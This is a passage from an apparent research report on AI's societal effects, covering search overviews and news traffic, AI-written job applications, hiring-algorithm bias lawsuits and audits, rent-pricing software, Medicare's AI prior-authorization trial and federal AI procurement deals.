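| Other searches: share without such a click | 50% | 47% |

Overviews therefore reduced clicks by 38% when they appeared. The extension changed nothing on the other pages, and the two groups behaved almost identically there, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8%. Visitors who clicked stayed about as long in both groups, although Google has claimed that overviews send sites better visitors.

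Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where clicks fell from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. Overviews lower down made no measurable difference. Google chooses the position, so it might be able to restore many of the lost clicks by moving overviews down the page. But it may put overviews at the top for the questions that a summary can answer, in which case moving them would restore fewer clicks.

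People without overviews were just as satisfied with their searches, though a survey after two weeks could easily miss a few seconds saved on each one. A second experiment, cited in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), also found that AI in search reduces visits to publishers without improving users' experience.

AI answers may affect publishers differently when publishers provide the answers themselves. In autumn 2024 The Washington Post tested AI answers in its site's search. Each answer cited up to five Post articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), an analysis of 37,561 readers, found that the answers made readers' collective attention more diverse. The randomisation was slightly uneven, but adjusting for this barely changed the estimates. A reader who opens a cited article is still reading the Post, so the newspaper has a stronger reason than Google to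 design answers that lead people to its journalism.

### How much of the fall in news traffic is due to AI

Chartbeat, which measures web traffic for publishers, found that visits from Google Search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by about a third in the year to November 2025. Not all of the fall can be attributed to AI answers.

Agarwal and Sen's figures allow a rough check. Overviews appeared in 42% of searches. Across all searches, people clicked about 0.53 times per search and would have clicked about 0.62 times without overviews, a loss of roughly 15%. If news sites lost as much as other sites, overviews would explain less than half of the fall. They would probably explain even less, because they already existed when Chartbeat's year began, and only their spread since then could have reduced traffic further. But the experiment covered only desktop computers, and overviews may discourage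 more clicks on phones, where they can fill the screen.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, studied traffic to Wikipedia when Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States. They compared English articles with the corresponding articles in other languages, which the change presumably didn't affect. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), they also estimated that traffic fell by about 15%. The agreement is partly luck, since people use an encyclopedia differently from a news site, and something else might have reduced English traffic at the same time.

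*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) notes that Google also made a major update to how it ranks results in August 2024, three months after overviews arrived, so a comparison of traffic before and after that summer reflects both changes. News traffic had already dropped in 2023. Direct visits, which don't come through Google, have also kept falling, and overviews can't easily explain that.

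Some people have moved to other AI products. PPC Land reports on a study of the three dates when OpenAI let more people use ChatGPT's search feature. The study found that wider access reduced traditional search by 9.4%. This is also an effect of AI, but Google couldn't reverse it by removing overviews. ChatGPT sends some readers back to publishers, though AdExchanger reports that these visits don't make up for the losses. But AdExchanger also cites figures from the marketing firm Semrush showing that, for search terms that produce overviews, the share of searches without a click fell from over 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October. People may be learning to click past the summaries, or Google may be showing them for different searches.

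AI answers have very probably reduced news traffic, and Google's overviews are one substantial cause among several. The experiment gives a much better estimate of the overviews' effect than the total fall in traffic does.

### From a lost click to a missing story

People who have never used AI can lose out if the sites they rely on can no longer pay for their work. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* gives the examples of the music site Stereogum, which blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D, which closed after its traffic fell by 90%. These explanations come from the sites' owners, and sites that did well had less reason to talk to reporters.

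Suppose a local newspaper earns $900,000 a year, a third of it from people who arrive through Google. If a third of those visits disappear, it loses $100,000, about the cost of one reporter. If the paper then cuts the reporter who covers the county government, print subscribers lose that coverage, and so do radio listeners whose station repeats the paper's stories.

In *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020), Gao, Lee and Murphy found that after a local newspaper closed, local governments' borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points, probably because fewer people were watching how officials spent money. Taxpayers cover the increase, even if they read no news. The study looked at closures before generative AI, so it supports the last step in the chain, from closures to costs for non-readers, but doesn't show that AI overviews have closed any newspapers.

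*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) warns that lost traffic could greatly weaken the incentive to report new information. This is most plausible for sites that depend on advertising and report facts that fit into a paragraph. A newspaper with loyal subscribers needs Google less and may be able to sell its articles to AI companies. Readers who depend on free local news are therefore probably most at risk.

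### Whether publishers can refuse

A reader can scroll past an AI overview, but that doesn't restore a reporter's lost job. Publishers might protect reporters' jobs by keeping their articles out of overviews. They could always block Google's crawler, the program that collects web pages, but then their pages would also disappear from ordinary search results.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that this left publishers with too little choice. In October 2025 it designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA set rules for Google without first proving that the company broke the law. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), imposed on 3 June, obliges Google to let publishers withhold their content from its AI features and from AI training. Google may not punish them for this in its ordinary search rankings. It must also credit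 sources clearly and tell publishers how people engage with their content in AI answers. The CMA gave Google nine months to make all the changes.

Google began testing an opt-out switch with some British site owners the same day. A site that opts out gets no traffic from the AI features but keeps its place in ordinary results (InternetUA, *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google*, 2026). *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google will offer the controls worldwide. If it does, a British regulator will have given this choice to publishers in countries that have little power over Google.

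Opting out may be worth less than it seems, because an overview can still appear when one publisher leaves. Suppose ten newspapers report the same council decision. If one opts out, Google can summarise the other nine, and the summary still sits above everybody's links. The newspaper that left gains few readers and loses the clicks from citations, which Agarwal and Sen put at about 8% of all clicks. If all ten left, Google would have little to summarise. Each newspaper may therefore stay in while wishing everyone would leave, like a student on TikTok. Competition law may prevent them from agreeing to leave together. A newspaper with an exclusive story is in a stronger position.

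The CMA expects the right to opt out to help publishers negotiate payment. *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that new deals with Google prevent publishers from opting out, so some may already be giving up that right. Payment could still fund reporting, but a large publisher is more likely to get a good deal than a small local site. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), an American research centre, argued during the consultation that the CMA's proposals didn't address the causes of Google's market power. That seems right, because although the opt-out limits what Google can do with an article, Google still decides how much of the page its own answer takes up.

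### Job letters that no longer count

AI can also disadvantage people who write their own job applications. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an action can reveal a person's ability if it is harder for less able people. Suppose a letter tailored to a job takes a capable programmer five minutes and a weak one 30, and each would spend up to 15 minutes to improve their chance of being hired. Only the capable programmer writes one, so an employer can learn something from the letter even if the job involves no writing. If AI lets both produce it in ten seconds, the employer can no longer use the letter to tell them apart, and a capable programmer who still spends five minutes writing her own gains no advantage from it.

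Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this idea with data from Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. They studied about 61,000 small coding jobs posted from January 2021 to July 2024 and the 2.7 million applications for them, each made up of a price and a short written proposal. They had a language model score how well each proposal suited its job on nine criteria, such as whether the writer had read the details and understood the goal. If a worker had copied a proposal almost word for word from another application, the researchers gave it no credit for tailoring. On a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

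Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as a $26 cut in price would have, with the average bid at about $149. Workers who spent longer on their proposals wrote more tailored ones and were more likely to complete the job, so employers had good reason to value tailoring. After ChatGPT spread, employers valued tailored proposals much less, and the proposals no longer predicted who would finish the work. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took less effort looked more tailored.

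These changes don't show who lost work, because AI may also have changed which jobs employers offered and how productive workers were. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market before ChatGPT. In it, capable workers find it easier to write a good proposal, employers use proposals and prices to judge them, and workers choose their effort and price with this in mind. The researchers then removed the proposals from the model and left everything else the same:

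- Employers hire the most capable fifth of workers 19% less often, and the least capable fifth 14% more often.
- Average wages fall by 5%, and employers fill 1.5% fewer jobs.
- Workers' total gains from the market fall by 4%, while employers' gains rise by less than 1%.

Employers gain so little because they pay less but hire less capable workers. Capable workers tend to ask for more pay, so they lose out when employers have little besides price to compare. A worker's record on the site is a poor guide to ability, since such visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability.

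The percentages come from a simulation, not from a count of actual hires after 2022. The simulation assumes that proposals are useless to employers, which is more extreme than reality if some employers can still spot a thoughtful one. It also leaves out ways employers might respond, such as paid tests. The effect may be smaller for longer jobs, where employers can hold interviews. Some employers also use AI to sort applications, which is a separate problem for applicants.

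In the model, a capable programmer who writes her proposals without AI does worse, but a weak one who does the same may do better, because employers can no longer tell the two apart. Galdin and Silbert could not compare users with non-users, because they could see who used the site's AI tool but not who used ChatGPT elsewhere.

Applicants also face more competition. The average job received 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and an application's chance of success fell by 55%. Some of this growth may be unrelated to AI. If Freelancer.com withdrew its own writing tool, workers would still have ChatGPT and its rivals, so most of the applicant's loss comes from the technology rather than any one company's choice.

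### Whether people have started to talk like ChatGPT

Early versions of ChatGPT unusually often used certain words, such as "delve" and "meticulous". Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, asked whether these words then became more common in speech. To identify the words, the researchers had OpenAI's models polish human-written texts and noted which words became more frequent. A later version of the study covers 824,634 podcast episodes published up to April 2026 that software had classified as unscripted conversation.

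Because "delve" might have been getting more popular anyway, the researchers forecast how often each word would have been used without ChatGPT. They based each forecast on a mix of other words that ChatGPT neither favoured nor avoided and whose combined use had followed the same path as the word's before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology podcasts than forecast. It was only 9% above forecast in a sample covering all topics, and 7% below in sports podcasts.

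There is good evidence that ChatGPT caused at least part of the rise. The words it favoured most rose fastest, and when the researchers repeated the analysis with false, earlier release dates for ChatGPT, they found no similar change. Of the 36 most favoured words, 28 became more common. The researchers say that ChatGPT may have affected the comparison words too.

They also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot, which used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. This shows that a chatbot can change how its users speak, at least for a few minutes.

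The study does not show that the words spread to people who never used ChatGPT. Podcast hosts who talk about technology are among the people most likely to use it, and it is impossible to tell from the recordings who did. The researchers simulated how a widely heard source could reach people indirectly, but the simulation shows only that such spread is possible. A better test would follow hosts who avoid chatbots but interview people who use them.

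OpenAI could clearly change what its own models wrote, and later versions used "delve" much less. In the last six months of the data, podcasters in the all-topics sample used the word 35% less than forecast. But people had also begun to mock it as a sign of AI writing, so the change in OpenAI's models may not explain the fall. The mockery may do more harm than the word did, because an employer who sees "delve" in an applicant's letter may now think a machine wrote it, even if she has always used the word.

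### Slow effects and whole markets

Agarwal and Sen's two groups searched the same web. If overviews eventually caused a hundred local news sites to close, both groups would lose them, so comparing the groups would not reveal the loss. Participants were just as satisfied without overviews, but the test lasted only two weeks, so it can't show how satisfied people would be after ten years of overviews had changed what publishers could afford to produce.

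An experiment on job applicants can be even more misleading. Suppose 100 equally good people apply for ten jobs, and a researcher gives 50 of them an AI writing tool. Those 50 get seven of the jobs and the others get three. The researcher would conclude that the tool raised the chance of getting a job from 6% to 14%, a gain of 8 percentage points. But without the tool, everyone's chance would have been 10%. The tool raised its users' chance by only 4 points, and the other 4 points are harm to the people who didn't get it.

 

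Researchers can avoid this mistake by assigning whole markets at random, for example giving the tool to everyone in some cities and nobody in others. That is expensive, and it fails if people apply for jobs across city boundaries. Bursztyn and colleagues came close to this design by asking students about everyone at their university. Galdin and Silbert had no unaffected market to study, so they used a model, and their results depend on its assumptions.

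The British rules may soon allow a useful test. PPC Land reports that Google needs the full nine months to let publishers withdraw individual pages, which would mean early March 2027. A newspaper could then withdraw a random half of its pages and compare their traffic with that of the rest. It would learn what it gains by withdrawing on its own. That gain could be close to zero if rival newspapers' articles can replace the withdrawn pages, even if all the newspapers would benefit from withdrawing together.

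## Audits, inquiries and lawsuits: automated decisions about people

A job applicant whom a program ranks near the bottom usually gets a short rejection email and isn't told about the program. Most public knowledge of automated decisions therefore comes from auditors who test systems with invented personal details, from official inquiries, and from lawsuits that force companies to hand over documents.

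In these cases, as in the earlier benefits example, a vendor sells a system to a deployer, which applies it to people who had no part in the purchase. The deployers here include employers and landlords as well as public agencies. A tenant is at least her landlord's customer, though she doesn't choose his software. A job applicant is not a customer of the employer or the vendor, and she can be rejected for years because of an error that does the employer little harm.

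### A lawsuit against a hiring vendor

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports his claim that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. The speed suggests that no person read the application, but it doesn't show that the software used his age, race or health.

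Mobley relies on disparate impact, a legal theory under which a practice that harms a protected group more than others can be unlawful even if nobody intended the harm. Discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Workday was not the employer for the jobs he sought. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent because they had handed part of the hiring decision to its software. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's review, explains that she wanted to avoid a loophole in liability and that the ruling could expose many other AI vendors to claims.

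In *Derek Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted preliminary certification of a collective action, which allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the standard at this stage is low and that defendants usually ask the court to reconsider once both sides have gathered evidence. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Judge Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if it happened, was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. Workday also says that it doesn't reject anybody, but Lin thought that a low score might amount to a recommendation not to hire.

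No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. Law360's case tracker, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, reports that Workday failed in June 2026 to get the claims under California law dismissed. On 6 July Lin refused to let it appeal immediately against her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination law. Discrimination may be hard to establish because some employers can turn the AI features on or off, as Midpage notes in its summary, and a rejected applicant can't tell which employers had them on.

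The federal government has become less helpful to plaintiffs like Mobley. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported him earlier in the case, citing guidance on hiring algorithms that it later deleted. In April 2025 President Trump told the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private plaintiffs can still use the theory, but they must pay for the investigation themselves.

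### What audits of language models have found

An auditor can investigate bias without access to an employer's records by sending a model the same CV under different names. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, with names and other signs of identity assigned at random. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower ones. At a typical cutoff, the differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

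Wilson and Caliskan (2024) reported different results in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They tested three models that turn text into numbers and measure how closely a CV matches a job description. Across nine occupations, the models favoured names common among white people in 85% of tests and women's names in only 11%. These percentages don't show how large each difference was. Both studies found that Black men did badly, but their findings on women differed, which suggests that an employer can't infer one model's biases from an audit of another.

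These models are old, and neither audit tested a vendor's finished product, which may hide names or add other filters. Such audits are good evidence of how a model behaves under test conditions, but weaker evidence of how many people lost jobs.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models tend to prefer CVs they wrote themselves, even when the quality is similar. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. If this happens in real hiring, applicants could be rejected because they did not use the employer's model.

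### One model at every employer

A model that many employers use can reject the same person at all of them, while a biased or careless manager affects only the people who apply to him. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan call this dependence on a single system algorithmic monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021).

Suppose 100,000 well-qualified people each apply to the same five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the errors are independent, all five employers will wrongly reject about one person (0.1⁵ × 100,000). If all five use one model that gives the same result each time, they will all wrongly reject the same 10,000 people. Real systems probably fall somewhere in between. For example, five different models might all make more errors on the same tenth of applicants, perhaps because those people have unusual careers. If each model wrongly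 rejects 55% of that tenth and 5% of everyone else, its overall error rate is still 10%.

| Errors | Wrongly rejected at least once | Wrongly rejected by all five |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40,951 people | 1 person |
| Partly shared | 30,175 people | 503 people |
| Identical | 10,000 people | 10,000 people |

The employers make 50,000 wrongful rejections in every row, so an audit of any one employer would find the same error rate. With a shared model, fewer people are wrongly rejected, but those who are get rejected by every employer.

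Employers can also lose from monoculture, in which they all use the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan consider two firms that choose in turn from the same applicants. An algorithm may judge applicants better than either firm's staff, and each firm may do best to use it whatever the other does. Yet the two firms together can end up with worse hires than if both had relied on their staff, because the second firm chooses from the same ranking and adds no fresh judgement.

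Monoculture may also benefit some applicants. When a model rejects one person, another gets the job. Peng and Garg (2024) show in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* that a common algorithm can place more applicants with their first choice. It also reduces the advantage of sending many applications, since a second employer's answer will be the same as the first's. This could help someone who writes five applications by hand and competes with people whose AI tools send 200.

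Researchers have found shared errors in practice, though mostly outside hiring. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) divided how often every system fails the same person by how often this would happen by chance. In the table above, that ratio is 10,000 for identical errors and about 500 for partly shared ones. In their experiments, models that shared training data consistently failed the same people more often, while building on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. They found some cases that every system misclassified, and later improvements to individual systems rarely helped with those.

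Buying from another developer may not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models guessing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Testing directly for shared errors in hiring would require several employers' decisions about the same applicants, which employers have little reason to share.

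### Rents

Software that many landlords use can also affect rents. RealPage, a Texas company, sells programs that recommend what to charge for each flat. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued it, alleging that landlords gave the programs confidential information about their leases, which RealPage used to recommend rents to competing landlords. Landlords could then keep rents high without speaking to one another, rather than compete for tenants. RealPage denied breaking the law.

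In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that coordination through pricing software added an average of $25 a month to the rent of about 4.2 million flats, or roughly $1.3 billion a year. The White House Council of Economic Advisers put the cost in 2023 at $70 a month for tenants in affected buildings, or $3.8 billion in total. As the gap between them shows, both figures are uncertain, because they depend on a model of what landlords would have charged if they had competed. The software can also change rents for legitimate reasons. Calder-Wang and Kim found that landlords who used it raised rents faster in good times and cut them faster in bad times.

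In November 2025 RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement. The company would stop using competitors' confidential data less than a year old, and a monitor would check its compliance. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. In separate private cases, landlords and other defendants agreed to pay tenants more than $141 million, which is less than 4% of the White House's estimate of the cost to tenants in 2023 alone.

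A tenant who moves may find that the next building uses the same software. RealPage and its clients influence tenants together, because RealPage designed the system, but the system could coordinate rents only if enough landlords accepted its advice.

### Two benefits scandals before generative AI

The two best-known failures in public benefits did not involve generative AI. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated more than 25,000 parents as childcare-benefit fraudsters. Some had to repay tens of thousands of euros over a missing signature or a small error. From 2013, a risk-scoring program helped select claims for inspection and gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

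Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, used much simpler arithmetic. From 2015 officials took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and demanded money back if the result didn't match what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits while out of work appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She then had to find old payslips to prove otherwise. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people before it abandoned the method.

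In both countries, officials made the rules, and honest claimants had to disprove accusations without being able to see what they were based on. A better model would have made fewer errors, but the burden of proof would still have fallen on the claimant.

### Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval

Traditional Medicare, the US public health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, used to require advance approval for very few treatments. On 1 January 2026 it began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to review requests for 13 services that officials consider prone to fraud or misuse. A clinic may treat a patient without requesting approval first, but the company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

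Bill Curry, a 65-year-old who raises cattle in Oklahoma, used to drive two and a half hours every quarter for a spinal injection. In February his clinic told him that he now needed approval, so he had to come back about a month later, and the two trips took ten hours of driving (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*).

The companies earn money from refusals. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from the federal agency that runs Medicare, sets out the formula for each one:

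payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is roughly what Medicare usually spends when a patient in that area receives the service. The discount accounts for claims that Medicare was already refusing in 2025. The quality multiplier ranges from 90% for a company with the worst scores to 100% for one with good scores. If the benchmark is $1,000 and the discount is 10%, a company earns $225 for each refusal at the top score, $202.50 at the bottom score, and nothing for an approval. A company with the bottom score would therefore earn more than one with the top score if its careless reviews produced 12% more refusals that stood.

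CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* also requires a clinician to review every refusal and lets clinics resubmit a request as often as they like. A company gets at most one payment per patient for each service, bears the cost of reviewing resubmissions, and loses its payment if the patient wins on appeal. CMS can also withhold money or remove a company for poor work. Most of these rules make a refusal less profitable when someone contests it, so they do least for patients who give up. Those patients depend on CMS's audits and the clinician who reviewed the refusal for protection.

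In early results from Texas, the reviewers initially approved 62% of requests, and 84% after human review, compared with 92% in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine attributes these figures to a Washington Post analysis. The comparison is a little unfair, because CMS chose services that it thought doctors overused, and even perfect reviewers might refuse more of those. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS Innovation Center, told the Post he expected some variation at the start.

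EFF, a digital-rights group, sued CMS and obtained records showing that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months of the trial. One of them, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved. Companies are supposed to answer within three days, but one request waited 83 days. At the University of Washington's hospitals and clinics, answers took an average of 15 to 20 days in April, according to Senator Maria Cantwell's office. Before the trial, approval took one to three days.

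Some of the problems were ordinary disorganisation. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS complained to four of the six companies. Genzeon had 459 cases in New Jersey waiting for a decision letter, and patients can't appeal against a refusal they never receive. In Arizona, CMS learned in late February that Zyter had sent no decision letters at all. Zyter blamed technical faults and said that they hadn't affected its clinical reviews.

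Neprash and Barnett (2026) studied what happened to treatment in *Changes in Service Use Following the Introduction of AI-Enabled Prior Authorization in Medicare*. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives their main results:

| Change in use | WISeR states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other WISeR services | −22% | −4% |
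| Services planned for WISeR but left out | −2% | +5% |

If doctors in the six states had been cutting back for some unrelated reason, use of the services in the last row, which CMS left out of the trial, should have fallen sharply too, and it didn't. The trial therefore very probably caused most of the difference. But the effect faded in the second quarter, which could mean that clinics had learned what paperwork to send or that patients were getting delayed treatment. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* adds that the study can't show whether patients needed the care they missed.

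Refusals may not explain the whole fall in treatment. If every doctor in Texas had kept asking as before, a final approval rate of 84% would have cut treatment by 16% among the patients whom WISeR covers. The study found a fall of 15% to 20% relative to other states, but its data include patients with other insurance, so the fall among WISeR's own patients was probably larger. Some of the other states refused more requests than Texas, but some doctors probably also stopped asking, and counts of refusals don't include their patients.

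Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026) announced that from June, providers with approval rates of at least 80% would be exempt from some of the paperwork for a year. Congress may still end the trial. Hanson reports that a House committee voted in June to cut off its funding, but the temporary spending law that followed left it running until at least 11 December.

### How much belongs to the leading AI developers

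Specialist vendors and the organisations that hire them have most of the influence in these cases, none of which required a leading language model. Workday could change how it scores applicants at thousands of employers, and RealPage could change the rents it recommends for millions of flats. The Dutch and Australian governments built their own systems.

The six companies in WISeR are Cohere Health, Genzeon, Humata Health, Innovaccer, Virtix Health and Zyter, according to TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model*. Cohere Health is unrelated to Cohere, the language model developer. EFF notes that little is known about the AI the six companies use. One or more of them may rely on a leading developer's model, but the public can't check.

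Accounts differ on how much influence the vendors have. Hanson reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the programme effectively gave the companies authority over certain claims. Think Global Health quotes an engineer who says that CMS employees make the final decisions and that the technology plays little or no part. Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that it would automatically approve every request in Ohio until its software was ready. In any case, CMS chose the services and the payment formula, and it could remove the incentive to refuse requests by paying the same fee for every correct decision.

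In a few cases, the system does use a leading developer's model. Nevada agreed in 2024 to pay Google about $1.4 million for a system that reads the transcripts of unemployment-benefit appeals and drafts a decision for a state official to approve or change. The job site Indeed has used OpenAI's models to write messages explaining why a job might suit someone. OpenAI reported that these messages led to 20% more applications. Indeed's own system still chose the matches, so OpenAI's model affected how attractive a job sounded but not who saw it.

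As in the earlier benefits example, an update to Google's model could lead to more refusals in Nevada without Google knowing. The official can reject a draft, so Google's influence depends on how often she does. Nevada could measure that influence by having officials decide a random sample of appeals without seeing the draft.

Developers also write rules for their customers. OpenAI forbids automating high-stakes decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and insurance without human review, and Anthropic has similar requirements. These rules protect the people affected by the decisions, but developers have trouble seeing what customers do with a model's answers, and a rejected applicant can't enforce a contract between two companies. Open-weight models may have similar terms, which are even harder for their makers to enforce.

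### Notice, explanation and appeal

A person who suspects that a bad automated decision was made about them needs to confirm it, get an explanation, and reach someone who can change it. Several laws provide for parts of this, though some of the most ambitious have not taken effect.

| Law | What it offers the person judged | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Human review of significant decisions made entirely by machine | In force since 2018 |
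| EU AI Act | Notice and explanation for high-risk uses, including hiring and public benefits | Main duties postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| New York City hiring law | Notice, and a published yearly bias audit | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Illinois employment law | Notice, and a ban on discriminatory use of AI | In force since January 2026 |
| California privacy rules | Notice, and in some cases a way to opt out or appeal | Duties on automated decisions begin in January 2027 |
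| Colorado AI law | Notice, explanation and human review | Postponed, then rewritten; due in January 2027 |

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it helps to decide matters such as hiring, credit or eligibility for benefits. Its list of high-risk uses doesn't include setting rents. People will be entitled to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. Because the right covers only these systems, it may have little effect until the postponed rules apply.

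European data protection law already applies to some vendors. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The company that calculates it can then owe duties to someone who is a customer only of the lender. Judge Lin's agency theory does something similar for job applicants in the United States. But the European right covers only decisions made solely by machine, so a deployer may avoid it by having an employee approve each result. A court then has to decide whether the employee really considered the case.

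New York City's experience shows that a notice law can achieve little when deployers decide whether it applies to them. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted a bias audit and 13 a notice. They could not tell how many had broken the law, because an employer that thinks its software doesn't substantially replace human judgement need not publish anything.

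Appeals can work well for the people who use them. *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (Potter, 2026) describes an analysis of five large insurers, which found that patients who appealed against refusals in 2025 won about half the time. Potter adds that most people don't know they can appeal. Suppose a faulty model causes 1,000 wrongful refusals, one patient in ten appeals, and half of those win. The appeals would correct 50 refusals and leave 950 in place. If the deployer had recorded which version of the model handled each request, a regulator who found the fault could make the deployer reopen all 1,000 cases, including those of patients who had never heard of the model.

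## Case reports: government contracts with AI companies

The companies in Medicare's trial can delay a patient's injection only because a government agency hired them. Residents can't switch governments the way customers switch shops. They can vote, but hundreds of issues are at stake in an election, and a software contract is rarely one of them. A government's purchases can also affect people outside its borders, such as visa applicants and people its intelligence services monitor.

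### A year of AI for a dollar

In August 2025 three developers offered their AI to the whole US federal government for almost nothing. They made the deals under the OneGov programme with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates prices for federal agencies. Token Runner's *A Dollar a Year* (2026) lists the prices and end dates, and reports that by GSA's count the deals reach about 3.5 million federal employees.

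| Developer | Entry price for a year | Ran, with extensions, until | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 30 September 2026 | 50% off usage charges until the end of 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 31 October 2026 | 40% off usage charges |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | 15 November 2026 | A further extension |

The new OpenAI and Anthropic deals charge for tokens, fragments of words a model reads and writes. At half price, an agency whose staff use $2.5 million of AI a year at list price would pay $1.25 million, up from $1. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) describes the other terms of the OpenAI deal. There is no access fee or minimum order, so an agency can stop at any time. OpenAI must give GSA data on usage and savings, and the two sides will review progress after a year. The agreement also includes "most-favored pricing", which normally means that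 no comparable customer gets a better price. OpenAI could still raise its list price for everyone, though competition might prevent that.

Anthropic's new deal has no minimum purchase either (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google extended its deal three days after the old one expired (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

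By August 2026, GSA estimated that OneGov, which also covers ordinary software, had saved more than $1.6 billion (Robles (2026), in *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI*). Token Runner notes that an earlier figure of $1.4 billion was GSA's own unaudited comparison with list prices. An agency saves that much only if it would otherwise have paid list price for the same products, and many agencies probably wouldn't have.

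State, local and tribal governments can also use OpenAI's new terms, so the West Virginia office that handles the retired woman's food assistance could buy ChatGPT at a discount it might not have been able to negotiate alone.

### How a trial becomes hard to leave

These contracts barely tie an agency to its supplier. Dependence is more likely to come from what the agency does during the cheap year.

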